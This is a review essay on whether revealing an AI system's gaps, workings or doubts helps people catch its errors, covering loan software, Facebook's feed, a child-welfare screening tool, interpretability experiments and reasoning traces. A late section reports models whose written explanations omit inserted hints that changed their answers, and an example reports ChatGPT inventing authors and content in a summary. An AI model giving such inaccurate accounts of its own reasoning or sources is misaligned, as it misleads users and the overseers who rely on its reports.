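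The principles came from organisations that had avoided catastrophe. Similar organisations that suffered catastrophes may have followed some of the same principles, so the successful ones alone can't show which principles helped.

Other parts of Kaur and colleagues' proposal do involve groups. They suggest asking every member of a patient's care team to review the diagnosis individually before discussing it. In what they call adversarial design, several people look at the same output in different contexts so that someone is likely to flag a problem. A hospital could combine these measures with a seamful interface, but a person using a chatbot at home could not.

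### Sensemaking theory and the three remedies

Weick's theory also gives reasons to think the remedies could fail. He thought that an interruption arouses emotion, and that people then remember past events that felt similar, whether or not those events are relevant. Kaur and colleagues apply this to a police officer who monitors software that predicts where crimes will happen. One day the officer receives praise for several arrests and uses the software's explanations to justify them. The next day the officer sees angry social media posts about another arrest and writes about the software's failures instead, even though the model and its explanations haven't changed.

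Unlike the angry posts, a prompt that interrupts with information would be about the case at hand. But a doctor irritated by the prompts might still base their judgment of the model on that irritation, or dismiss the prompt without reading it.

The theory also counts against showing complex details. Weick held that people facing several possible interpretations are often already overwhelmed with information, and that clear priorities help them more than extra detail does. In another scenario, a company hires a salesperson because the software's explanation mentions their smile and enthusiasm. The explanation also includes a better candidate's qualifications, but the recruiters don't focus on them.

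Kaur and colleagues recognise the risk of overloading people and suggest presenting the details as part of a narrative. That could make the details easier to follow, but by their own account a plausible story stops people from looking for the accurate one. Their claim about retrospection suggests changing the order of events instead, so that the doctor makes a diagnosis first, then sees the model's prediction, and only then looks at the similar cases.

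## Which gaps in an AI system should users be shown?

Kaur and colleagues want designers to show people complex details of a model, but they don't explain how to choose which ones. *Seamful XAI*, which Ehsan and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2024, offers a method. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to help people understand why a system produced an output, and most of them examine the inside of the model. Ehsan and colleagues instead look for places where the designers' assumptions don't match the conditions in which people use the system. For example, a medical model trained on North American data may fail in South Asia, and a doctor there may not know where the data came from.

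### A loan refused under an old rule

Their main example is a loan application. Nadia, a loan officer, uses software that recommends whether to accept applicants. It recommends rejecting Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the features that influenced the recommendation, but nothing on the list looks wrong to her. However, the developers last updated the software in 2020, when applicants could have only three active loans, and new regulations raised the limit to five in 2021. Ahmed has four active loans, which the current limit allows but the old one didn't.

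The list of features shows why the software rejected Ahmed. Ehsan and colleagues want seams to answer a "why not" question too, in this case why the software couldn't take the new limit into account. If Nadia knew about the outdated limit, she could ask for a manual review. Ahmed and Nadia are fictional, but the researchers based the case on what loan officers told them about real lending software.

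### Finding seams before users do

To find gaps like this one, a design team first imagines ways the system could break down in use. It then asks what it could do to cause each breakdown. For instance, a team that wanted loan officers to turn away good customers could leave the software as it was after the law changed. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use the same method to find the causes of possible failures.

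The team looks for causes at six stages of the system's life, three of them after release. It writes each seam as an expectation and the reality that might contradict it. For the loan software, the results could look like this:

| Stage | Expectation | Possible reality |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Past borrowers resemble future applicants | Few past borrowers were self-employed |
| Training | The model weighs many factors | It depends too heavily on the credit score |
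| Testing | Test cases resemble the bank's customers | All the test cases came from city branches |
| Data inputs after release | Credit reports agree | Reports from different credit bureaus conflict |
| Use of outputs | Officers treat the recommendation as advice | Junior officers accept it to avoid an argument |
| Updates and maintenance | The software applies current rules | It still applies the limit of three loans |

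People who tried the method suggested the problems with credit scores and conflicting reports. The outdated limit comes from Ahmed's case, and the other entries are hypothetical.

Finally, the team decides which seams to show. Ehsan and colleagues recommend showing a seam if it helps the user do at least one of these things:

- act on the output in an informed way, for example by asking a colleague for a second opinion
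- contest the output, by giving the user a reason to say no to it
- adapt the output to a purpose or situation that the designers didn't plan for.

The team can hide a seam that serves none of the three goals. If too many seams remain, it can rank them by how many of the goals they serve, or by how well they fit the organisation's values and business goals. Ranking them by business goals could work against users, since a bank may have commercial reasons to hide that its software applies an old lending rule. Some participants in the study expected product teams and ethics teams to disagree about which seams to show.

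The method also treats the loan officer as the user, so the bank would show the outdated limit to Nadia. Ahmed would find out only if she told him.

### What participants thought of the method

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people in sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. Most were researchers, data scientists, designers, product managers or specialists in AI ethics, and only five were loan officers. All but one were new to seamful design. They watched a video about seams and their benefits, saw a worked example, and then looked for seams in the loan software with a researcher's guidance. Afterwards they applied the idea to a system from their own field.

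Participants came up with 85 seams and chose to show users 47, or about one per person. The breakdown they chose most often (17 times) was over-reliance, which the researchers grouped with automation bias and loss of skill. But the researchers had offered four sample breakdowns that participants could use unchanged, so the count may partly reflect the options they saw. Of the 47 seams, 35 came from the three stages after release, compared with the 24 or so expected if the seams had been spread evenly across all six stages.

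Participants' examples from their own fields show what they hoped seams would do. One described an airline pricing model built on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic, and thought that travel agents who knew this would neither trust its prices blindly nor reject them all. Others discussed radiotherapy planning software trained on North American data. One said that doctors in South Asia usually give larger doses per session because power cuts and machine failures interrupt treatment. Doctors who knew about the mismatch could adapt the software's plan and resist pressure to accept an American model.

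These predictions may be right, but the study measured only participants' opinions of a design exercise. Nobody used a working seamful system to make a decision, so there was no chance to catch or miss an error. Ehsan and colleagues describe their findings as formative rather than evaluative. The researchers had also just told the participants why seams were useful, which may have made them more enthusiastic.

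People's opinions of a system can be a poor measure of how well they perform with it, even when they have used a real one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's ratings of trust and preference didn't predict their performance on the same decision tasks.

### Can the user tell which outputs a seam affects?

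To reduce over-reliance, a disclosed gap should also help users identify wrong outputs, which the three goals don't require. A warning that "the training data may be skewed" gives Nadia a reason to contest any rejection, right or wrong, so it passes Ehsan and colleagues' test. But it doesn't help her find the wrong rejections. Telling her that the loan limit is outdated does, because she can see how many loans each applicant has.

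Suppose the software rejects 200 applicants in a month, and 30 of those rejections are wrong, including 20 caused by the old limit. Of the rejected applicants, 25 have four or five active loans, and five of those were rightly rejected for other reasons. An officer who knows about the limit can review those 25 applications and correct 20 errors. An officer who knows only that the software may be out of date doesn't know which rejections to check. If she reviews 25 at random, she will find an average of 3.75 errors (25 × 30 ÷ 200).

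One participant in the study wanted to see what share of decisions each seam affected, such as 35% for one and 10% for another. These figures would help a user estimate how often the software is wrong, but not which decisions are wrong. Showing a seam that affects 10% of decisions could be more useful than showing one that affects 35%, if users can recognise which decisions fall in the 10%.

When a seam is this easy to locate, it may be better to fix it than to show it. The developers could change the limit from three to five, or have the software send every applicant with four or five loans for manual review. Ehsan and colleagues agree that teams should fix what they can, and some participants valued their list of seams as a list of things to repair. But developers can't always update a model immediately, sometimes for regulatory reasons. The best seams to show are therefore those that developers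 can't yet fix and users can recognise in a particular case.

There may not be many seams like this, and the process can find only those that someone on the team imagines. Ehsan and colleagues suggest repeating it after release, perhaps every quarter, because the team can then learn from actual breakdowns.

### What Facebook's feed left out

An earlier experiment showed people a seam in a system they already used. Facebook's News Feed displays only a selection of friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois, and 25 of them (62.5%) thought the feed included everything their friends posted.

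The researchers then showed participants FeedVis, a tool that displayed all the posts by a person's friends in one column and only those that had appeared in the feed in another. Another view sorted friends by how many of their posts Facebook had shown. Participants could move friends and posts between categories to create the feed they would have preferred.

FeedVis corrected some false beliefs. Seven participants had assumed that certain friends never posted. The woman quoted in the paper's title had never seen a friend's posts and had taken this as a sign that they weren't close. Many participants were upset at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter when they saw what it removed, such as friends' birthday messages to one another.

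On average, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts. The filter therefore looked worse when the researchers showed its effects by friend than by post. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because there were three categories for friends and two for posts.

Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. The paper states that 83% of them had changed how they used Facebook, but it also reports no change for nine people, which would make the figure 70%. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, for instance by sorting posts by date or being more careful about which posts they "liked". Satisfaction with the feed stayed the same or rose for 24 people and fell for six. One participant stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

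FeedVis provides stronger evidence than the loan exercise because people saw a real seam in their own data, and most reported acting on what they learned. But Eslami and colleagues relied on self-reports and had no control group. The laboratory part of the study also took one to three hours, far longer than most people would spend on an on-screen warning. Since a feed has no correct answer, the study couldn't measure over-reliance.

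The study also shows how people discover seams without help. Participants who had been members for longer were not noticeably more likely to know about the filter, but those who adjusted their settings or posted often were. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, and they mentioned that Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached.

Users' complaints are therefore an incomplete guide to which seams designers should reveal. For *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020), Eiband, Völkel and colleagues collected 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. They extracted common problems from the negative reviews, then asked 286 people how they coped with these problems and what help they wanted. They concluded that designers should give people more control and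 explain a system's outputs rather than its processes. But people can complain only about problems they notice, and many of the Facebook users in the 2015 study had blamed their friends for what the filter did.

### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence about real decisions comes from a system that wasn't seamful. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20 for them. If any child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

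Some time after the launch, the county discovered a fault. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated scores from incorrect information. Most of the scores were still close to what they should have been, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions:

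| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Any mandatory flag | 66% |
| A mandatory flag that the tool displayed by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Any other score of 11–15 | Around 30% |

Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, even though rejecting a flag required a supervisor's approval. But they also rejected 34% of all flags, so much of the 43% may reflect a general willingness to overrule the tool. The results for scores that were too low are stronger. Workers investigated these cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores, and the investigations more often found a need for help. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

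The 57% isn't quite a rate of over-reliance, because the recalculated score is only a prediction and a caller's account could justify an investigation even when the correct score was low. The tool did influence decisions, though. Before its launch, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, compared with 71% afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught errors because they could still read the original records and knew what the caller had said. The workers had also learned to make these decisions without a score. The tool displayed no explanation and none of the information it had used, and the researchers weren't sure whether showing this information would have helped. Workers might have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the displayed information and stopped reading the original records, in which case they would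 have missed more children at risk. A designer who reveals a seam therefore has to consider what users might stop checking as a result.

### How workers found the tool's gaps

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing 13 workers at the same hotline. The workers compared scores with what they knew about a family. In one case, the tool had included the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in custody disputes had reported each other repeatedly, and workers thought these reports had raised the score.

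These are seams in Ehsan and colleagues' sense, since the tool's assumptions about relatives and repeated reports didn't fit these families. A larger mismatch was that the tool estimated the risk of outcomes such as removal from home over two years, while workers mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. Some were willing to consider both long-term risk and immediate safety but weren't sure how to combine them.

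The county published documents about the tool but told its workers little about it, because the designers feared that workers would manipulate the information they entered to get the score they wanted. So workers studied the tool themselves, guessing scores before seeing them and discussing surprising ones with colleagues. Sometimes they calculated a score with and without a relative to see how much that person affected it.

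The workers' theories about the score were often correct, but not always. They rightly believed that earlier reports about a family raised it. They also thought that adding people to a report raised it. This was true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered the score. One worker told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, and then saw a score rise after new allegations were added to the case. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information.

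The fear that users will manipulate a system is a good reason to hide some seams. But secrecy may not have prevented manipulation here, because one worker was already careful about which allegations to enter in case they raised the score unfairly. Workers also distrusted the tool because of the secrecy. Several wanted to know which factors and people had contributed most to a score, and some wanted an easier way to test the effect of removing one.

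Workers who recognised a bad score didn't always reject it. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and some workers followed scores they disagreed with because they were afraid of overriding too many. Workers also had to explain each override of a mandatory flag in writing. The designers meant this to encourage reflection, but workers found it tedious, and some may have accepted a flag to avoid the extra work. In the loan example, telling Nadia about the outdated limit would achieve little if her manager discouraged manual reviews.

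The observations also show why interviews alone can't measure reliance. One worker said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers later watched the same worker change a recommendation from no investigation to investigation after seeing a high score.

Workers' independent judgment also reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of related research on the same tool. One worker, for example, thought that a prison sentence from ten years earlier was irrelevant to a family's present situation.

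But ignoring a useful score can also do harm. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when workers had an algorithm's support. The experiment compared having this support with not having it, so it can't show which seams workers should see. It does suggest that warnings about a tool's weaknesses could endanger children if they led workers to disregard good predictions.

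### Seamful tools since 2025

Searches of recent preprints found no 2025 or 2026 study that built a seamful AI interface and measured the decisions people made with it. The closest examples are design tools and tools for learning about language models.

*Seams as Trace Infrastructure* (Gelosi, 2026) describes software that designs shelves around a person's belongings. It arranges the outlines of the objects, builds walls around them, and prepares the parts for a laser cutter. Users can inspect the result of each stage. Five people designed shelves with it during a twelve-week study. One wondered why the compartments for her collection of delicate bones were so large. A diagnostic view showed that the software added a margin around each object, so she trimmed the outlines to make the compartments smaller. One compartment was then too tight, and she had to swap two of the bones.

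This user could understand the seam, change it and see what happened, much as Chalmers and Galani recommend. She also discovered her mistake as soon as a bone didn't fit. A loan officer who wrongly rejects an applicant gets no such feedback, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft and colleagues look for seams inside the model, noting that seamful work on AI has concentrated on how organisations use systems. Their tool adapts activation patching for non-experts. In this technique, a researcher runs a language model on two different inputs, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the activity helped to produce the output.

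Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, doubt that information about a language model's internal activity would help most people use it. They describe a high-school student who wanted to know whether ChatGPT could summarise papers for his homework. To find out, Ehsan asked it to summarise a paper he and Riedl had written. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and added a third dimension, "cultural", to a framework that had only two. Ehsan almost missed the addition, even though the framework was his own.

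Ehsan and Riedl argue that knowing what activates a particular artificial neuron wouldn't have helped the student with his homework. A general warning that chatbots invent things wouldn't have helped him find the wrong sentence. They suggest software that breaks a question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check. For the summary, a smaller question might be "How many dimensions does the framework have?", whose answer the student could check against the paper.

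## Does showing how a model works help people catch its errors?

Ehsan and Riedl doubted that information about artificial neurons would have helped a student find the dimension ChatGPT invented. Experiments with much simpler models partly support their doubt. In one series, people who could see exactly how a model calculated its predictions were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes than people who saw only the predictions.

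### A model that overvalues bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Participants were given predictions from a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment, including $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. Some participants saw these amounts (the clear model) and others saw only the predicted price (the black box), but the predictions were the same.

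The model worked well for ordinary apartments, but it ignored the relationship between bathrooms and bedrooms. To exploit this flaw, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which one or two residents would hardly need. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who had a model gave higher prices on average than those who had none. Those with the clear model stayed closest to its inflated prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and all prices scaled down to a tenth, had the same result. Results for a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were mixed.

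People with the clear model understood it, and when it used only two features, they were better than anyone else at guessing its predictions. But this didn't lead them to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where adopting its price would have made them more accurate.

The flaw was visible in the amounts on the screen, which the researchers had used to design the odd apartments. Knowing how the model worked therefore helped the researchers find its weaknesses, but it did not help people who were trying to price an apartment.

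Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, since people with so many numbers to read may not have noticed what was strange about the apartment. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, some of whom were told in a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the message, those with the clear model again did worse than those with the black box. Estimates were better among people who saw it, and the difference between the two models was no longer significant.

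The difference also disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model. Anchoring could explain part of this result. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and people with the clear model guessed accurately, which gave them a high number to start from. But the fourth experiment left out this guess and people with the clear model still did worse, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

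The message in red revealed much less than a display of the model's full workings, but it was more useful because it was about the apartment on the screen. The researchers could write it because they already knew which apartments were unusual. A real system would need some way to detect unusual cases, such as a separate model.

### Explanations that increase agreement

The amounts in the apartment model apply to every prediction. Most explanations instead cover a single output, for example by showing which words in a review most influenced the model. Early experiments suggested that these explanations made people more accurate, but the AI systems tested were usually much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people working alone judged 51% of reviews correctly, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with this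 AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they agreed blindly.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), one of the studies that *Sensible AI* cites, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. All participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the LSAT answer.

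On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. Adding an explanation of the answer did not change their accuracy significantly (88%), because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects on the LSAT questions.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who didn't. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the AI because most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Getting feedback after every answer would have helped them learn this.

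Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Accuracy didn't improve significantly when a researcher, rather than software, chose which phrases to highlight. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. This makes sense because the AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews in its less confident half, so someone who became suspicious of all 25 would have doubted more right answers than wrong ones.

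### Mazes with a wall in the way

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

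The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) ones. Searching a large maze takes a long time, but it is easy to follow the highlighted route and check whether it crosses a wall. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants received the same route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze one step at a time. These directions contained as much information as the line, but people who received them over-relied about as much as people who received no explanation.

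In the most obvious version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero. In an experiment with 114 people, people also over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results are the best evidence that an explanation can reduce over-reliance without a pause or any other restriction. But the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible error, and everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall. The highlighted words in a beer review can't be checked against such an obvious rule. "Refreshing" may be a good reason to call a review positive even if the last sentence says the beer was undrinkable.

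### What detail does to the work of checking

The three sets of experiments disagree less than their headline findings suggest, because the details required very different amounts of work:

| Task | Detail | How a user could find an error with it | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing an odd apartment | Amount added for each feature | Work out that bathrooms count for too much | Rose |
| Judging beer reviews | Influential words | Read the rest of the review anyway | Rose |
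| LSAT questions | Argument for the AI's answer | Compare the argument with the other options | Rose |
| Large maze | Highlighted route | Look for a crossed wall | Fell |
| Large maze | Written directions | Trace every step | No clear change |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier studies and similarly concludes that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer, so knowing how the model reached the answer is not enough.

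Each kind of detail might change one or more terms in the earlier formula, in which checking is worthwhile when *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*. The highlighted route lowered *c*, the effort a check takes, and raised *d*, the chance that the check would reveal the error. The amounts in the apartment model may have lowered *d* by taking attention away from the apartment. A persuasive argument for a wrong LSAT answer may have made people underestimate *q*, the chance that the answer was wrong.

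This account fits the results, but except in the maze experiments, researchers came up with it after seeing them. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and nobody has compared all these kinds of detail on a single task. Fok and Weld also argue that for most tasks, no type of explanation makes a model's output easy to verify.

### Reasoning traces

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some chatbots show users the trace or a summary of it. A trace can run to many paragraphs of ordinary language, so it gives far more detail than a highlighted word.

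Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't work out for themselves. Their participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering students. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

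| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the trace reduced under-reliance from about 40% to 25% and did not change over-reliance. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as explanations did in Bansal's experiments. These results are more favorable to traces than the study's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

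People who saw arguments for and against an answer did best at catching wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement amounts to about seven judgments. A larger study would need to confirm it.

Traces that participants found unhelpful may have been more useful for judging answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct, compared with 56% when they found it helpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have served as a warning. If so, a tidy summary could remove that warning.

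### Which mistakes readers notice

People find some errors in a model's reasoning much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture, a description of a moral situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. They had planted errors in most of the reasoning texts and asked participants directly whether there was an error. Participants reported one in 69% of texts with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but in only 39% with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of texts without one.

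Missing steps were the most common flaw researchers found in reasoning from six models. This is a basic weakness of showing people more text, because they can check the steps it includes but have to work out for themselves what is missing. Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to report errors but didn't change how much they trusted the model.

Everyone in this experiment had to consider whether the reasoning was flawed, which few people do when reading a chatbot's answer. Biswas and Lin argue that, across the field, controlled studies can show that explanations and other cues affect people, but real conversations mix many cues together.

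The layout of a trace also affects how well people catch errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people, using text from OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in a plain series of steps. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

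Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, turned a model's reasoning into diagrams that linked each conclusion to the claims for and against it. On verbal problems, especially hard ones, the 204 participants matched their trust to the model's correctness better with diagrams than with text. On visual problems, they did worse with diagrams. In both cases they preferred the format that helped them less. They found the diagrams tiring on verbal problems and engaging on visual ones.

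A better layout can make checking quicker and more accurate. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports an experiment in which 125 people checked solutions to math problems. People given interactive versions of the reasoning performed better than those given ordinary text. They were also faster, taking 57.9 seconds with an interactive diagram and 64.7 seconds with text. As with the highlighted route through the maze, the benefit came from making the same kind of information easier to use.

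### Is a reasoning trace a seam?

A trace is text the model wrote, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. This makes it unlike a map of Wi-Fi strength, which is useful because it reflects the actual signal.

The reasoning trace a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, and the model's later explanation can leave this influence out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three models and found that the hints reliably changed the answers. In over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints, the models did not mention the inserted text when asked to explain the change.

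Readers can't easily tell which steps in a model's reasoning text influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured this influence and asked people to identify the influential steps from the text. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They evidently followed the text as they would a human argument, but the model had used it differently.

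A reasoning trace can help someone check an answer even if it doesn't show how the model reached it. If a trace states that three tickets at $14 each cost $52, the reader can see that the total should be $42. The reader is checking the argument as written, much as a teacher checks a student's proof. But the trace can't show that the model ignored a suspicious source or favoured an answer for a reason it never wrote down.

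The seam is the mismatch between the model's reasoning trace and the computation that produced the answer. An interface that presents the trace as a record of the model's thinking hides this seam, however much text it displays. A label could reveal the seam, for example by stating that the model may have reached its answer in another way. But that warning would apply to every answer, so it wouldn't help people decide which ones to reject.

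### Changing a model's internal states

PatchLens avoids this problem because it displays the model's internal activity, not the model's written account. Lincroft and colleagues arranged this activity in a grid, with a row for each piece of the input and a column for each layer of the model. Each cell shows the word closest to the model's state at that point. Users carry out activation patching by dragging a cell from one grid to another. For example, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" if the user drags in the right cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

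Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens (32 people) or Transformer Explainer (29 people), a popular tool that teaches how the parts of a language model fit together. Afterwards, PatchLens users correctly answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions about language models, compared with 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference smaller than 2.2 questions, so it doesn't establish whether one tool taught more than the other.

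PatchLens encouraged people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people in the other group. PatchLens users also found their tool slightly less demanding. But they rated their understanding higher than their test results justified on six of nine topics, compared with one topic for the other group. One of their lowest scores was on the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which is probably the topic that matters most for over-reliance, though only two questions covered it.

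The trial didn't test whether anyone became better at rejecting wrong answers. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether this kind of teaching would help. In a 2025 study by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't stop people from adopting its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the right ones. In another study, a two-hour workshop improved students' judgments of a chatbot's responses. The workshop was longer, so the difference may come as much from practice as from what people learned about how the model works.

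### Which details are worth showing

Kaur and colleagues hoped that complex details would make users reluctant to simplify. Given the evidence from the apartment and LSAT studies, that is too broad to defend. A narrower approach would be to show a detail when it helps the user find a mistake in the current output with less work than doing the task unaided.

Showing how a model works helps people catch its errors only if a wrong output looks different from a right one and the user knows what the difference means. The highlighted route through a maze met both conditions. The radiologist in *Sensible AI* saw the warning sign on the X-ray but didn't know what it meant, and explained it away. A brief note that the model sometimes responds to how a hospital takes its X-rays might have prevented this, though a complete list of the model's inputs and weights probably wouldn't have.

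A designer can test a detail about how the model works before release by giving people a mix of right and wrong outputs, with and without the detail, and measuring how many of each they accept and how long they take. If people who see the detail reject more wrong outputs but also more right ones, it has made them suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. If they take as long as they would to do the task without the model, most will probably stop looking at the detail after the test.

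Details that fail this test may still help someone else. The amount the apartment model added for each bathroom distracted people estimating prices, but an auditor with a few hours could use it to find the flaw and have it fixed before anyone relied on the model.

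## Does showing a model's doubts and fallibility change what people accept?

An interface can show that an answer may be wrong without showing how the model works. The red message in the apartment experiment did this, and it helped because it appeared only when the apartment was unusual. Most chatbots instead display a permanent notice that they make mistakes. Other signals of reliability include confidence scores, hedged wording, highlighted words and links to sources.

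### What makes a signal useful

Consider again a model that gets 80 of 100 answers right, and suppose that the interface marks some of its answers as doubtful:

| Answers marked as doubtful | Marked answers that are wrong | Unmarked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20% | (none unmarked) |
| 40 right, 10 wrong | 20% | 20% |
| 8 right, 12 wrong | 60% | 10% |
| 18 right, 2 wrong | 10% | 22.5% |

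A mark on every answer leaves the user where they started, with a one-in-five chance that any answer is wrong. So does a mark on a random half. To help on its own, a mark has to appear on a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones:

odds that a marked answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers marked ÷ share of right answers marked)

In the third row, the interface marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so the odds that an answer is wrong rise from 20:80 overall to 60:40 among marked answers. In the last row, the marks mislead people because unmarked answers are more likely to be wrong than marked ones.

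A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of its answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. A model that is right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 80% confidence in every answer, but like a permanent warning, that score wouldn't help users tell which answers were wrong. A badly calibrated model that reported 99% on right answers and 90% on wrong ones would be very useful to anyone who had learned to distrust 90%.

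### Permanent warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 186 medical students chose between two possible diagnoses for each of three cases. After each choice, they read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other diagnosis. Some also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

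The title overstates the result. The students rejected most of the advice even without a warning, so the warning had little acceptance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving or doubling the odds of a change. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The trial therefore measured how readily students followed ChatGPT but couldn't show whether they over-relied on it.

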